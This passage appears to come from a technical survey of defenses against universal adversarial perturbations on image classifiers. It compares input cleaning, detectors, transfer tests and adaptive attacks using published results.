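Borkar and colleagues tested JPEG compression against the DeepFool loop at a budget of 10. It raised GoogLeNet's restoration accuracy from 0.691 to 0.830, barely changed VGG-16's or ResNet-152's, and lowered CaffeNet's from 0.596 to 0.554. Unless JPEG made the perturbed images harder to classify, CaffeNet must have lost about 5 points or more on clean images. Feature distillation, a version of JPEG redesigned for neural networks, scored 0.671 on CaffeNet and 0.676 on ResNet-152, well below pixel deflection's 0.873 and 0.845.

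Akhtar and colleagues also found that universal patterns fool networks less often when images are compressed, but they rejected compression as a defense because the right setting is hard to choose. Strong compression harms clean images, and the defender doesn't know which images are clean.

Diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into realistic pictures by removing a little noise at a time, offer a more powerful way to clean images. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds random noise to the image to mask any perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. More noise masks the perturbation better but also erases more of the picture, which the model must fill in. The method is too slow for real-time use and cannot defend against changes in color.

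In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested DiffPure, JPEG and NRP against universal perturbations with a budget of 10 on five ImageNet classifiers. NRP is a cleaning network trained to bring the perceptual features of a perturbed image close to those of the clean one. The table shows average fooling ratios for stochastic PGD and for Zhang and colleagues' own stronger attack. The averages without a defense come from their results for the same five networks.

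| Defense | Stochastic PGD | Zhang and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 95.9% |
| JPEG | 67.7% | 80.1% |
| NRP | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| DiffPure | 37.8% | 39.7% |

The patterns were almost certainly computed on each classifier without its defense. The effectiveness of JPEG compression again depends heavily on the network. Under stochastic PGD, the fooling ratio with JPEG is 91.9% on AlexNet and 42.6% on ResNet-152.

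DiffPure gives the lowest ratios, but they include labels that purification itself changes, so a ratio of 38% does not mean that the perturbation still fools the classifier on 38% of images. Purification changes some labels even on clean images, because the diffusion model redraws details that the classifier may depend on. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many labels change this way. Purification could account for most of the changes, since the ratio stays between 36% and 41% for every network and attack they tried. If a surviving pattern caused most of them, we would expect the ratio to vary more, as it does with JPEG. Measuring accuracy on purified images, both clean and perturbed, would settle the question.

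*Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) describes a universal perturbation that people can add to their photographs to stop others from editing them with a diffusion model. The perturbation remained highly effective after diffusion-based purification, so purification doesn't neutralize every universal perturbation. This doesn't contradict the results for DiffPure, because the target here was an image editor rather than a classifier.

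### The limits of an unaware attacker

In a fixed-perturbation test, the attacker searches for the pattern v that does the most damage to the classifier alone, k(x + v), but the defended system is k(R(x + v)), where R is the cleaning step. The accuracy measured in this test is therefore only an upper limit on the defended system's accuracy under the pattern that damages it most, which may be far lower.

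A classifier with two pixels, a and b, shows the problem. Suppose its score is 3a + b, the sign of the score decides the label, and the attacker may change each pixel by at most 1. The strongest upward pattern is (1, 1), which raises the score by 4. Now suppose a defense subtracts the average of the two pixels from both. The pattern (1, 1) becomes (0, 0) and has no effect, so the defense passes a test that uses only this fixed pattern. But an attacker who knew about the subtraction would immediately find the pattern (1, −1), which has an average of zero, so it gets through unchanged and still raises the score by 2.

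The same thing happens with real defenses. When Borkar and colleagues computed the pattern through the PRN, they reached a fooling ratio of 0.87 on CaffeNet with the PRN in place, close to the 0.9 they reached without it. Related work on other kinds of attack suggests the same. *DRIFT* (2026) reports that a patch attack on robot controllers succeeded 2% of the time against JPEG, but 28.7% of the time once the attacker took JPEG into account. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) found that JPEG protects vision-language models best at compression settings the attacker has not prepared for. *Keep It Real* (2025) estimated a worst-case accuracy of 14.1% in a small test of per-image attacks through a diffusion purifier.

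A failure in a fixed-perturbation test is more conclusive than a success. An attacker unaware of the PRN can defeat it by raising the budget from 10 to 15, so an informed attacker with that budget can do at least as well by using the same pattern. The high scores of feature regeneration show protection only against an unaware attacker, which is useful if the operator can keep the defense secret.

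## Detectors built for noise that is the same on every image

A detector decides whether an image carries a perturbation, so that the system can clean the image, reject it or alert an operator. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) trained a small network, attached to a classifier, to separate genuine images from perturbed ones. Universal patterns should be easier to detect than per-image noise, because the attacker reuses one pattern, which has to be strong enough to fool the classifier on many different images. But most of the evidence for these detectors comes from tests against attackers who don't know the detector exists.

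### Inspecting what a cleaning network removes

The detector that Akhtar and colleagues pair with their cleaning network, the PRN, examines the changes that the PRN makes to an image:

1. Pass the image through the PRN and subtract the cleaned version from the original.
2. Convert the difference to greyscale.
3. Apply the discrete cosine transform, which expresses the difference as a sum of wave patterns and gives a coefficient for each.
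4. Take the logarithm of each coefficient's absolute value.
5. Feed these numbers to a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two groups of examples.
6. If it reports a perturbation, send the cleaned image to the image classifier. Otherwise, send the original.

The subtraction should remove most of the picture, which would otherwise hide a faint pattern. The logarithm keeps a few strong waves from outweighing the weak ones. The PRN may also change clean images, so the support vector machine has to learn how those changes differ from the changes to perturbed images.

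Akhtar and colleagues measured how often the detector was right on their half-perturbed test set, where guessing would score 50%.

| Network | Test patterns | Trained on the same norm | Trained on the other norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | ℓ2 | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| GoogLeNet | Max-norm | 98.5% | 81.3% |
| CaffeNet | ℓ2 | 98.1% | 84.2% |
| CaffeNet | Max-norm | 97.8% | 97.9% |
| VGG-F | ℓ2 | 92.5% | 92.5% |
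| VGG-F | Max-norm | 98.6% | 98.1% |

The largest drop is on GoogLeNet, from 98.5% to 81.3%, when the detector is trained on ℓ2 patterns and tested on max-norm ones. Akhtar and colleagues attribute this drop to the patterns' size. GoogLeNet's max-norm patterns are harder to detect because their average ℓ2 length is about 2,400, compared with about 2,850 for the other two networks.

Size can't be the whole explanation. The ℓ2 training patterns were only 2,000 long, so the detector failed on patterns longer than those it had learned from. It also handled the same max-norm patterns very well when trained on that kind. On CaffeNet the drop does come with a move to shorter patterns, from about 2,850 to 2,000, but the same move on VGG-F causes no drop. The detector probably learns some features specific to one kind of pattern, and how much that matters varies by network.

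### Matching an image against known patterns

In *Locally Optimal Detection of Stochastic Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Goel and Moulin (2020) point out that untargeted patterns push images into only a few labels, so a detector tested on them might fail on more varied attacks. They computed patterns aimed at every class, with 50 per class for CIFAR-10, ten for CIFAR-100 and two for ImageNet. They then trained both the PRN detector and their own detector on these patterns.

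Their detector starts from a standard result in statistics. For a given rate of false alarms, the test that catches the most perturbed images compares how probable the image is with and without a perturbation. When the perturbation is weak, this reduces to a correlation between the image and the average pattern for each target class. Goel and Moulin convert the image to greyscale, cut it into tiles of 8 by 8 pixels, and model ordinary tiles with a bell curve of mean μ and covariance C. The score is

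max over t of Σᵢ h(t)ᵢ · C⁻¹(xᵢ − μ),

where xᵢ is the i-th tile and h(t)ᵢ is the matching part of the average pattern for class t. Multiplying by C⁻¹ plays down whatever varies a lot between ordinary tiles. If overall brightness has a variance of 1,000 and fine checkered detail has a variance of 10, a unit of checkered detail counts a hundred times as much. The detector fires when the remaining detail lines up closely enough with one of the stored averages.

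On three ImageNet classifiers, this detector was right on 95.3% to 98.1% of images and the PRN detector on 94.0% to 97.9%. The PRN detector therefore also works on patterns made by a method other than the DeepFool loop, provided it trains on them. Goel and Moulin also tested an older detector that summarizes each image by its principal components, the directions in which images vary most. It had achieved low error rates on photographs of faces, but on ImageNet it scored 50%, no better than chance. Goel and Moulin don't mention holding back any patterns for testing, so the detectors may have been tested only on patterns they had trained on.

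The correlation detector also runs at least 100 times faster than the PRN detector, according to *Fast Locally Optimal Detection of Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022). However, in *Locally optimal detection and randomization defenses against universal adversarial perturbations*, Goel (2022) found that an attacker who knows the detector can compute patterns that evade it and still make the classifier output the target class at a high rate.

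### A shadow classifier

*TwinNet* (Ruan and Dai, 2018) keeps the protected classifier's convolution layers and attaches a second set of classification layers, called a shadow classifier. Ruan and Dai train it on images whose label changes when they add a universal pattern. From the features of either the clean or the perturbed version, it learns to predict the label that the original classifier gives the perturbed one. For example, if the pattern makes the original classifier label a terrier as a macaw, the shadow classifier learns to output "macaw" with or without the pattern, so the two classifiers agree on the perturbed terrier and disagree on the clean one.

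The detector measures agreement by the cosine of the angle between the two lists of class probabilities. Suppose there are only two classes, and the shadow classifier gives the terrier probabilities of 0.1 for "terrier" and 0.9 for "macaw". If the original classifier gives 0.9 and 0.1 on the clean image, the cosine is 0.22. If it gives 0.2 and 0.8 on the perturbed image, the cosine is 0.99. Ruan and Dai set the threshold at 0.45. (Their printed rule flags images below the threshold, which contradicts their own explanation.)

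The test covered six networks, using publicly released DeepFool-loop patterns at a budget of 10 and 5,000 ImageNet images with their perturbed copies. The detector caught 72.7% of perturbed images on average, from 66.6% on VGG-F to 76.8% on VGG-16, and flagged 6.0% to 6.5% of clean ones. The paper describes the test set as having 1,000 classes in one place and ten in another, so it's unclear how varied the images were.

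The hit rate probably understates the protection on some networks. If a pattern fails to change the label, the original classifier still outputs "terrier" while the shadow classifier outputs "macaw", so the detector treats the image as clean. On VGG-16, the pattern leaves 21.7% of labels unchanged and the detector misses 23.2% of perturbed images, so most of the misses may be harmless. On CaffeNet, the pattern leaves only 6.7% of labels unchanged but the detector misses 29.8% of perturbed images, so at least 23% of perturbed images get a changed label and go undetected.

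The test was also easy. In Ruan and Dai's plot of the GoogLeNet results, the attacker uses the same pattern that the shadow classifier was trained on, and the main results probably come from the same setup. With patterns computed for the other five networks, the hit rate on GoogLeNet ranged from 58.8% to 76.5%. The defense should add little computation because the two classifiers share their convolution layers, though the paper gives no timings. Ruan and Dai argue that an attacker would find it hard to fool both classifiers at once, but they did not try such an attack.

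### Unusually strong activations

A pattern that overrides the content of most pictures has to produce a strong response inside the network. *Real-time Detection of Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) introduced HyperNeuron, a detector that looks for this response in a chosen layer. It averages each of the layer's activation maps and compares each average with that map's averages on 50,000 clean training images. If a map averages 0.40 on clean images with a standard deviation of 0.05, and an incoming image raises it to 0.60, the map is four standard deviations above normal. HyperNeuron averages the largest deviations and flags the image if that average exceeds a threshold.

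Setting the threshold requires only clean images, but choosing the layer requires attacks. Co and colleagues computed patterns designed to excite each of the 16 blocks of ResNet50 and picked the block where detection worked best on average. For patches, which cover a small area with large changes, they chose a later block and used the spread of each activation map instead of its average.

The tests used the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. A stochastic PGD pattern with a budget of 8 made ResNet50 misclassify 83.5% of images, and the detector scored a randomly chosen perturbed image higher than a randomly chosen clean one 95% of the time. For patterns of size 10 aimed at five different classes, that rate was at least 94%. Weaker patterns were harder to detect, but they also fooled the classifier less often.

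The detector discards an image if either block flags it, and Co and colleagues set each block to flag 5% of clean images. On average over several attacks, the detector reduced the share of perturbed images that were accepted and mislabeled from 80.3% to 13.5% for whole-image patterns, and from 88.7% to 11.1% for patches. It also reduced the share of clean images that were accepted and correctly labeled, from 76.1% to 72.9%. The block used for whole-image patterns lowered this share by only 2.6 points on its own, so if it did flag 5% of the test images, ResNet50 would have mislabeled about half of those anyway.

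Co and colleagues compare HyperNeuron's 13.5% with 29.8% for feature regeneration and 48.7% for an adversarially trained ResNet50. This comparison favors the detector because it counts a discarded image as a success, even though the image gets no label. Feature regeneration, by contrast, labels about 70% of the perturbed images correctly. If an attacker put a sticker on a car's camera, discarding nearly every frame would prevent wrong labels but leave the car with almost no labels. The adversarially trained network already mislabels 46.2% of clean images, so the patterns add only 2.5 points to its error rate, much as in earlier tests of adversarial training.

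Discarding inputs makes more sense for an ad blocker, which Co and colleagues also tested. The blocker finds advertisements in a picture of a web page, and the attacker wants a pattern that works on any page. On 225 screenshots, a pattern of size 1 halved the number of advertisements found, and a different pattern of size 0.3 doubled the number by causing false detections. Activations in several layers separated perturbed pages from clean ones almost perfectly.

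In batches of 64, ResNet50 takes 1.18 milliseconds per image, and HyperNeuron adds 0.86. Co and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the defense, whose attacks succeeded on average 53% as often as they did against an undefended network.

Attribution maps, which show how much each part of an image contributed to the classifier's decision, are another possible signal. *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* (Ning, Dai and colleagues, 2024) found that these maps differ significantly between clean and perturbed images. An attacker can target this signal too, and the paper presents universal patterns that mislead the classifier and the maps together.

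### Why most alarms can be false

These tests use clean and perturbed images in roughly equal numbers, but perturbed images may be rare in practice. Suppose that one image in 1,000 carries a pattern and that a detector errs on 5.4% of clean images and 5.4% of perturbed ones. Among a million images,

real alarms: 1,000 × 0.946 = 946

false alarms: 999,000 × 0.054 = 53,946

share of alarms that are real: 946 / (946 + 53,946) ≈ 1.7%.

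At TwinNet's average rates, 1.2% of alarms would be real. For half of all alarms to be real, a detector that catches 95% of perturbed images could flag only about one clean image in 1,050.

The 5.4% is the PRN detector's overall error on GoogLeNet for ℓ2 patterns. Akhtar and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so equal error rates on clean and perturbed images are an assumption, and other results in their paper suggest that false alarms are more common than misses. GoogLeNet's restoration accuracy was 97.0% when the PRN cleaned every image and 97.4% when it cleaned only those the detector flagged. A pattern left in place removes roughly three quarters of the accuracy, so missing 5.4% of perturbed images should have lowered restoration accuracy by about two percentage points. Leaving most clean images alone could have raised it by only about one point. The detector therefore probably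 missed fewer than 5.4%, unless it mainly missed images on which the pattern didn't fool GoogLeNet. If every error was a false alarm, the detector flagged about 10.8% of clean images, and only 0.9% of alarms in the example would be real.

A false alarm does less harm in this system than in one that discards images, since the classifier still receives a usable picture. With equal error rates, however, the PRN would prevent mistakes on roughly 475 of the 1,000 perturbed images and clean about 54,000 images unnecessarily. If cleaning makes the classifier wrong on an extra 1% to 2% of the unnecessarily cleaned images, it causes 540 to 1,080 new mistakes, more than it prevents.

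### Using the repetition

All the detectors above judge each image separately, so they don't use the fact that the pattern repeats across images. No published detector appears to combine evidence from many incoming images to find a whole-image pattern, though one might exist in work on other kinds of data.

Pooling scores across images could make detection much easier when most images from one source carry the pattern, as they would with a sticker on a lens. Suppose the pattern raises a detector's score by half a standard deviation, too little to notice in a single image. Averaging the scores of 100 unrelated images shrinks the random variation tenfold, so the same rise is now five standard deviations. Video would need more than 100 frames because neighboring frames resemble each other. Pooling helps far less when perturbed images are rare. If one image in 1,000 carried the pattern, reaching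 five standard deviations would take 100 million images.

*SentiNet* (2018) uses repetition differently, to detect patches rather than whole-image patterns. It cuts out the region of an incoming image that most affects the classifier's decision, pastes it onto many clean images, and counts how many are then misclassified. A region that fools the classifier on many of them is probably an attack. This tests directly for universality, but it still examines one incoming image at a time, and it works only if the attack can be cut out of the image. Co and colleagues cite a detection rate of 98.5% with 4.8% false alarms for SentiNet on a patch covering about a quarter of the image, compared with 94.9% and 5.0% for HyperNeuron on a similar attack against a different network. On similar hardware, SentiNet takes about two seconds per batch, which is too slow for live video, while HyperNeuron adds 0.055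 seconds for a batch of 64.

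## Transfer tests: perturbations computed on other networks

An attacker who cannot obtain the target network can compute a pattern on a substitute and use it against the target. This often works because networks trained on the same images learn similar features, so a pattern that misleads one partly misleads another. Transfer is stronger between networks of similar design, as Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*.

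They also point out that most transfer tests favor the attacker, because the substitute and the target share a training set and a list of classes. When they trained simple two-class substitutes on pictures from services such as Flickr, the resulting perturbations lowered the accuracy of ordinary ImageNet networks by 11 to 21 points on average. The tests below nearly always use ImageNet for both the substitute and the target, so they represent a fairly well-informed attacker.

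### Feature regeneration against foreign patterns

Borkar and colleagues used the DeepFool loop to compute patterns of size 10 on five networks, then tested each pattern on all five, with and without feature regeneration. For each network, the table compares its own pattern with the pattern from another network that leaves the defended network least accurate.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Own pattern: no defense | Own pattern: regeneration | Source of hardest foreign pattern | Foreign pattern: no defense | Foreign pattern: regeneration |
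|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 56.4% | 10.9% | 54.2% | VGG-16 | 43.1% | 45.7% |
| VGG-F | 58.4% | 15.0% | 55.0% | VGG-16 | 41.7% | 49.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 68.6% | 26.0% | 65.3% | VGG-16 | 47.2% | 63.7% |
| VGG-16 | 68.4% | 24.0% | 65.5% | CaffeNet | 54.9% | 61.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 27.0% | 76.1% | VGG-16 | 62.6% | 76.3% |

On CaffeNet, regeneration recovers 95% of the accuracy lost to the pattern computed on CaffeNet itself, but only 20% of the accuracy lost to the pattern computed on VGG-16, or 2.6 points out of 13.3. This is the worst result among the 20 pairings of a network with another network's pattern. The median recovery in those pairings is about 70%, compared with 92% to 95% when the pattern was computed on the network under attack. On GoogLeNet, regeneration recovers more than three quarters of the loss whichever network the pattern was computed on.

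VGG-16's pattern is therefore a stronger attack on the defended CaffeNet than CaffeNet's own pattern, even though it is much weaker when CaffeNet is undefended. A fixed-perturbation test that uses only the classifier's own patterns would not show this.

Borkar and colleagues suggest that regeneration also works against perturbations computed on other networks because different networks share some of their vulnerable directions. The results for CaffeNet and VGG-F, two small networks of similar design, fit this explanation. The pattern computed on each one harms the other more than any pattern from a third network does, and regeneration recovers 85% to 90% of the loss. VGG-16's pattern probably harms CaffeNet partly along directions that were absent from the regeneration units' training.

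They also computed patterns on CaffeNet and ResNet-152 with regeneration in place, then tried them on three other defended networks. Restoration accuracy ranged from 0.889 to 0.963, and they conclude that the defense stops patterns from transferring. However, these patterns seem to do more damage than patterns computed on the same two networks without the defense. Based on the clean accuracies calculated earlier, the defended VGG-F's accuracy falls to about 48% under the new CaffeNet pattern, compared with 55.6% under the old one, and to about 46% under the new ResNet-152 pattern, compared with 51.3%. The new patterns are stronger in five of the six pairings, so an attacker can benefit from knowing only what kind of defense the target uses.

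### A cleaning network moved to another classifier

Akhtar and colleagues tested each PRN, their input-cleaning network, against patterns computed on networks other than the one they had trained it to protect. The table shows defense rates for max-norm patterns.

| PRN trained for | VGG-F patterns | CaffeNet patterns | GoogLeNet patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 92.2% | 93.5% | 88.4% |
| CaffeNet | 88.9% | 95.2% | 85.4% |
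| GoogLeNet | 74.8% | 73.8% | 96.4% |

Akhtar and colleagues do not say which classifier received the PRN's output in the mixed cases. The undefended scores from Borkar and colleagues suggest that it was the one the patterns came from, not the one the PRN was trained for. An undefended GoogLeNet keeps 51.9% accuracy under CaffeNet's pattern, a restoration accuracy of 0.88. If GoogLeNet was the classifier, a score of 0.738 would mean that the PRN made accuracy much worse. The undefended CaffeNet scores 0.596 under its own patterns, so 0.738 would be an improvement if CaffeNet was the classifier.

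The experiment therefore probably transfers the defense, not the attack, to a new network. If so, and if accuracy on clean images doesn't drop, CaffeNet labels about 27% of perturbed images correctly with GoogLeNet's PRN. It labels about 51% correctly with its own PRN and 11% with no defense.

Akhtar and colleagues expected the PRN to carry over best between similar architectures, and the good results between VGG-F and CaffeNet fit that expectation. But similarity is symmetric, so it doesn't explain why VGG-F's PRN scores 88.4% on GoogLeNet's patterns while GoogLeNet's PRN scores only 74.8% on VGG-F's. The length of the patterns doesn't explain the difference either. With ℓ2 patterns, which all have a length of 2,000, GoogLeNet's PRN still drops from 97.4% on its own patterns to 77.3% on CaffeNet's.

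### Stripes designed to transfer to defended networks

The patterns so far were not designed to transfer. In *Regional Homogeneity*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2019) tried to make one pattern that works on defended networks without access to any of them. They had observed that perturbations computed directly on ordinary networks look like fine-grained noise, while those computed on adversarially trained networks are coarser, and neighboring pixels tend to change together. This difference appeared in both per-image and universal perturbations, and even with networks that outline organs in CT scans. Li and colleagues inferred that defended networks are vulnerable to perturbations that are uniform within regions.

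To produce such perturbations, they take the loss gradient of an ordinary network and pass it through a small "gradient transformer module". The module first mixes the three color channels at each pixel, which takes nine weights and three constants. It then divides the image into regions, by default one for each column of pixels, and rescales each value x in a region:

y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation within the region, and γ and β are numbers the module learns for that region. Finally, the module adds the original gradient back. The attacker keeps only the sign of the result, so every pixel value moves up or down by the full budget. To train the module, Li and colleagues add this perturbation to an image and adjust the module to raise the ordinary network's loss.

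The module produces the same perturbation for every image because it underfits, though the procedure doesn't require this. It has 12 + 2K parameters for K regions, or 610 for an image 299 pixels wide, which is too few to fit a separate perturbation well to each of 5,000 training images. Training instead produces an output that works reasonably well for all of them. When Li and colleagues inspected the trained module, its constants far outweighed the parts that depend on the gradient. When they used only four training images, the color-mixing step still responded to the gradient.

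Feeding the trained module an array of zeros produces a single fixed pattern. Each column has the same value from top to bottom in each color channel, so the pattern consists of vertical stripes.

They tested it on nine defenses, using 5,000 ImageNet images:

- total variance minimization, which smooths out differences between neighboring pixels;
- the high-level guided denoiser, a cleaning network described earlier;
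- random resizing and padding of the input;
- three networks with ensemble adversarial training, which uses examples computed on several other networks;
- PGD adversarial training;
- adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar outputs for the clean and perturbed versions of an image;
- adversarial training with feature denoising.

With Inception-v3 as the source, a striped pattern of size 16 raised the error rate by 21.6 points on average. Results from two other ordinary source networks were similar. The table shows the error increases for Inception-v4 in percentage points.

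| Defense | Error on clean images | Increase: DeepFool-loop pattern, size 16 | Increase: stripes, size 16 | Increase: stripes, size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance minimization | 37.4% | 6.3 | 37.1 | 58.4 |
| High-level guided denoiser | 18.6% | 1.4 | 23.4 | 59.8 |
| Resizing and padding | 19.9% | 2.4 | 20.2 | 57.6 |
| Ensemble training, three networks | 21.3% to 25.0% | 1.9 to 2.3 | 21.2 to 27.5 | 58.5 to 62.5 |
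| PGD training | 40.9% | 0.3 | 2.2 | 29.7 |
| Logit pairing | 48.6% | 10.1 | 20.3 | 42.1 |
| Feature denoising | 35.1% | 0.2 | 1.9 | 31.8 |

Testing with only the DeepFool-loop pattern would have made most of these defenses look nearly immune. The stripes more than double the error rates of the guided denoiser and random resizing, which took first and second place in a 2017 defense competition. The attacker had access to neither the classifier nor the defense, so an unrealistically well-informed attack can't explain these failures.

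PGD training and feature denoising again lose only about two points at size 16, in line with the earlier tests on adversarially trained ImageNet networks, but they lose about 30 at size 32. Xie and colleagues, whose method these two defenses follow, trained on perturbations of size 16 at most, so the larger stripes are well outside the training range.

On one of the ensemble-trained networks, stripes with random signs raised the error rate by 14.0 points, compared with 24.6 for Li and colleagues' trained stripes, which were computed on Inception-v3. An attacker could therefore get more than half of the trained stripes' effect without a substitute network. The DeepFool-loop pattern from Inception-v3 added only 1.9 points. These defenses seem to have learned to handle fine noise but to have little protection against coarse structure.

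The striped pattern also beat the best per-image transfer attack in the comparison by an average of 9.6 points. A universal attack cannot outdo the strongest per-image attack at the same budget, so the transferred per-image attacks must have been far from the strongest possible. Such attacks have since improved. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) reports that per-image examples computed on Inception-v3 succeeded 89.7% to 96.2% of the time against three networks with ensemble adversarial training.

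### Stronger patterns and better substitutes

The DeepFool loop is also the weakest of the main algorithms for transfer between undefended networks. Zhang and colleagues computed patterns of size 10 on five networks and tested each one on the other four. The fooling ratios below are averages over those 20 pairings.

| Images used to compute the pattern | DeepFool loop | Stochastic PGD | Dynamic maximin attack |
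|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 39.8% | 56.1% | 64.3% |
| 500 | – | 32.2% | 59.4% |

The dynamic maximin attack, described earlier, is the paper's own method. Its adjustments to the substitute's weights and images start small and grow during the attack, because starting with the hardest version gave worse results. A pattern that has to fool many slightly different versions of the substitute probably relies less on the quirks of one set of weights, which would explain why it transfers better. The attack also transfers better between architectures. Its patterns, computed on a vision transformer, changed 54.6% of the labels that five convolutional networks assigned, compared with 40.5% for stochastic PGD.

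Zhang and colleagues did not report transfer between networks with a defense in place. In their earlier tests with input cleaning, the new attack clearly outperformed stochastic PGD only when the defense was JPEG compression, so better transfer between undefended networks may help little against some defenses.

Weng and colleagues computed 12 universal patterns on an ordinary ResNet-50, using six loss functions and two sets of images, and tested them on networks retrained for robustness. The patterns changed 73% to 95% of the ordinary network's labels, but only 10% to 13% on a ResNet-50 with adversarial training at a max-norm budget of 1. They changed 29% to 74% on a ResNet-50 trained with a mixture of ordinary and artistically restyled pictures, and 26% to 64% on one trained with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each picture. Restyling and AugMix make networks less dependent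 on texture or more tolerant of natural corruption, but even patterns computed on another network change their labels on many images.

The low ratios for adversarial training would be weak evidence on their own, but they are consistent with the results of Mummadi and colleagues' direct attacks on networks trained with small per-image budgets.

Most of these tests use ordinary networks as substitutes, and an attacker could choose better ones. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared substitutes across 36 architectures and found that adversarially trained ones produce per-image examples that transfer significantly better. Shafahi and colleagues saw the same with their universally trained CIFAR-10 network. The effect is less certain for universal patterns on ImageNet, but the coarse perturbations Li and colleagues observed on hardened networks, and the success of their stripes, suggest that it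 holds there too.

### Using transferred patterns to check a direct attack

High accuracy in a transfer test is weak evidence that a defense works, because undefended networks can also score well. The undefended ResNet-152 has 72.6% accuracy under VGG-F's pattern, only 6.4 points below its clean accuracy, so a defense that raises this to 76.9% had little lost accuracy to recover.

Transferred patterns are more informative when a tester compares them with a direct attack on the defended system. An attacker with full access can also use stored or transferred patterns, so the best direct attack must do at least as much damage as any such pattern of the same size. If a transferred pattern does more damage, the tester's direct attack was not the best possible one.

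The guided denoiser fails this check. Borkar and colleagues report that it keeps 68.9% accuracy on ResNet-152 under stochastic PGD computed through the denoiser. Under a GAP pattern computed without the denoiser, its restoration accuracy is 0.663, which means it averages 52.4% accuracy over clean and perturbed images. If its accuracy on the perturbed half were still 68.9%, its accuracy on the clean half would be only 36%, which is implausibly low. The GAP pattern must therefore be far more damaging than the one the direct attack found, so 68.9% cannot be the denoiser's worst-case accuracy.

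Feature regeneration has a similar but smaller gap, keeping 73.1% under direct attack and about 65% under a stored pattern from the data-free method. The direct attack was run on a version with extra training against such attacks. That version might also resist the stored pattern better, so this comparison is less conclusive.

A failed check often means that the defense hides its gradients, so the direct attack has no useful direction to follow even though the weakness remains. Single-step adversarial training is the standard example. Tramèr and colleagues, whose work Akhtar and colleagues review, found that the robustness it gives weakens against examples computed on other networks. But a direct attack can also fall short because it took too few steps or left its loss uncapped. One way to tell these causes apart is to start the direct attack from the transferred pattern. If further steps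 make the pattern more damaging, the gradients are useful and the original attack was probably a poor search. If they don't, hidden gradients are the more likely explanation, although the transferred pattern could already be close to the worst one available.

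## Adaptive attacks: perturbations computed through the defense

To learn what an informed attacker can do, a tester has to compute the perturbation on the defense and classifier together. This rule comes from research on per-image attacks. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, got past ten detectors, including the one that Metzen and colleagues attach to a classifier, largely by including each detector in the loss that their attack optimized. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from one conference. Seven relied on giving the attacker unhelpful gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one in part. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then circumvented thirteen more defenses whose developers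 had tried to test them adaptively, though no single attack would have worked on all thirteen.

Universal perturbations are weaker than per-image attacks, so a defense that fails against per-image attacks may still hold against universal ones. But the same testing method can be used for universal perturbations with few changes.

### Writing the objective

Let f be the classifier, R the cleaning step in front of it, D the detector's score for an image, and τ the score above which the detector raises an alarm. If the system rejects flagged images, a universal attacker looks for the pattern v that achieves

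max over ‖v‖ ≤ ε of E[ L(f(R(x + v)), y) − λ · max(0, D(x + v) − τ) ].

The first term is the usual loss, capped as before but measured after the cleaning step. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, for every image that sets off the detector. Suppose one pattern gives an average loss of 2.0 but exceeds the detector's threshold by 0.5 on every image, while another gives 1.5 and never exceeds it. With λ = 2, they score 1.0 and 1.5, so the attacker picks the second pattern. With λ = 0.5, the first pattern scores higher, so the attacker picks it even though the detector catches it. Attackers therefore try several values of λ and count as successes only the images that the system both accepts and mislabels.

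E averages over images and over any random choices the defense makes, such as how far it shifts or resizes the picture. The attacker draws a new random choice for each image at each step, as the defense would, and averages the gradients. This adds little to a universal attacker's task, because the pattern already has to work on thousands of pictures and resized versions are just more pictures.

Defense steps without useful gradients require a different method. JPEG compression rounds numbers, and 3.4 still rounds to 3 after a tiny change, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues run the real step when computing the output, but use the gradient of a smooth substitute when working backward. For rounding, the substitute can be the unrounded number.

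These attacks don't require the images that the classifier will later receive. Mummadi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the architecture and weights, can compute gradients for any input, and has other images of the same kind.

### The attack on the perturbation rectifying network

Akhtar and colleagues foresaw that attackers could compute perturbations through the PRN, their cleaning network. They replied that the operator can keep the PRN and its detector secret, and that stronger perturbations are easier to detect. They also present this secrecy as a solution to a known problem with retraining, which is that attackers can find new universal patterns for the retrained network.

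Borkar and colleagues ran the attack with the DeepFool loop, a perturbation budget of 10 and a target fooling ratio of 0.85. On CaffeNet without the PRN, the loop met that target in fewer than two passes over its images and ended at 0.9. With the PRN included, it still reached 0.87.

Computing the perturbation through the defense leaves only 13% of predictions unchanged. Accuracy can exceed 13% only if the pattern corrects some wrong predictions, which should rarely happen. Under stored patterns, CaffeNet with a PRN keeps about 49% accuracy. The attacker didn't need a larger budget or stochastic PGD, the stronger of the two standard algorithms.

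Like retraining, the PRN leaves the network vulnerable to new patterns. Fine-tuning VGG-F on ten stored patterns lowered the fooling ratio of a new pattern by more than 17 points, while the PRN lowered the ratio on CaffeNet by about three points. The two networks differ, but simple retraining seems to have given more protection against an informed attacker.

### Would the detector have helped?

Borkar and colleagues mention access to the PRN's gradients but not to its detector, so the 0.87 is presumably for the PRN alone. The detector would probably have made little difference, because when it flags an image, the classifier receives the PRN's cleaned version, and the attacker has computed the pattern to survive that cleaning. The detector can help only if it misses the pattern and the pattern also fails to fool the unprotected classifier.

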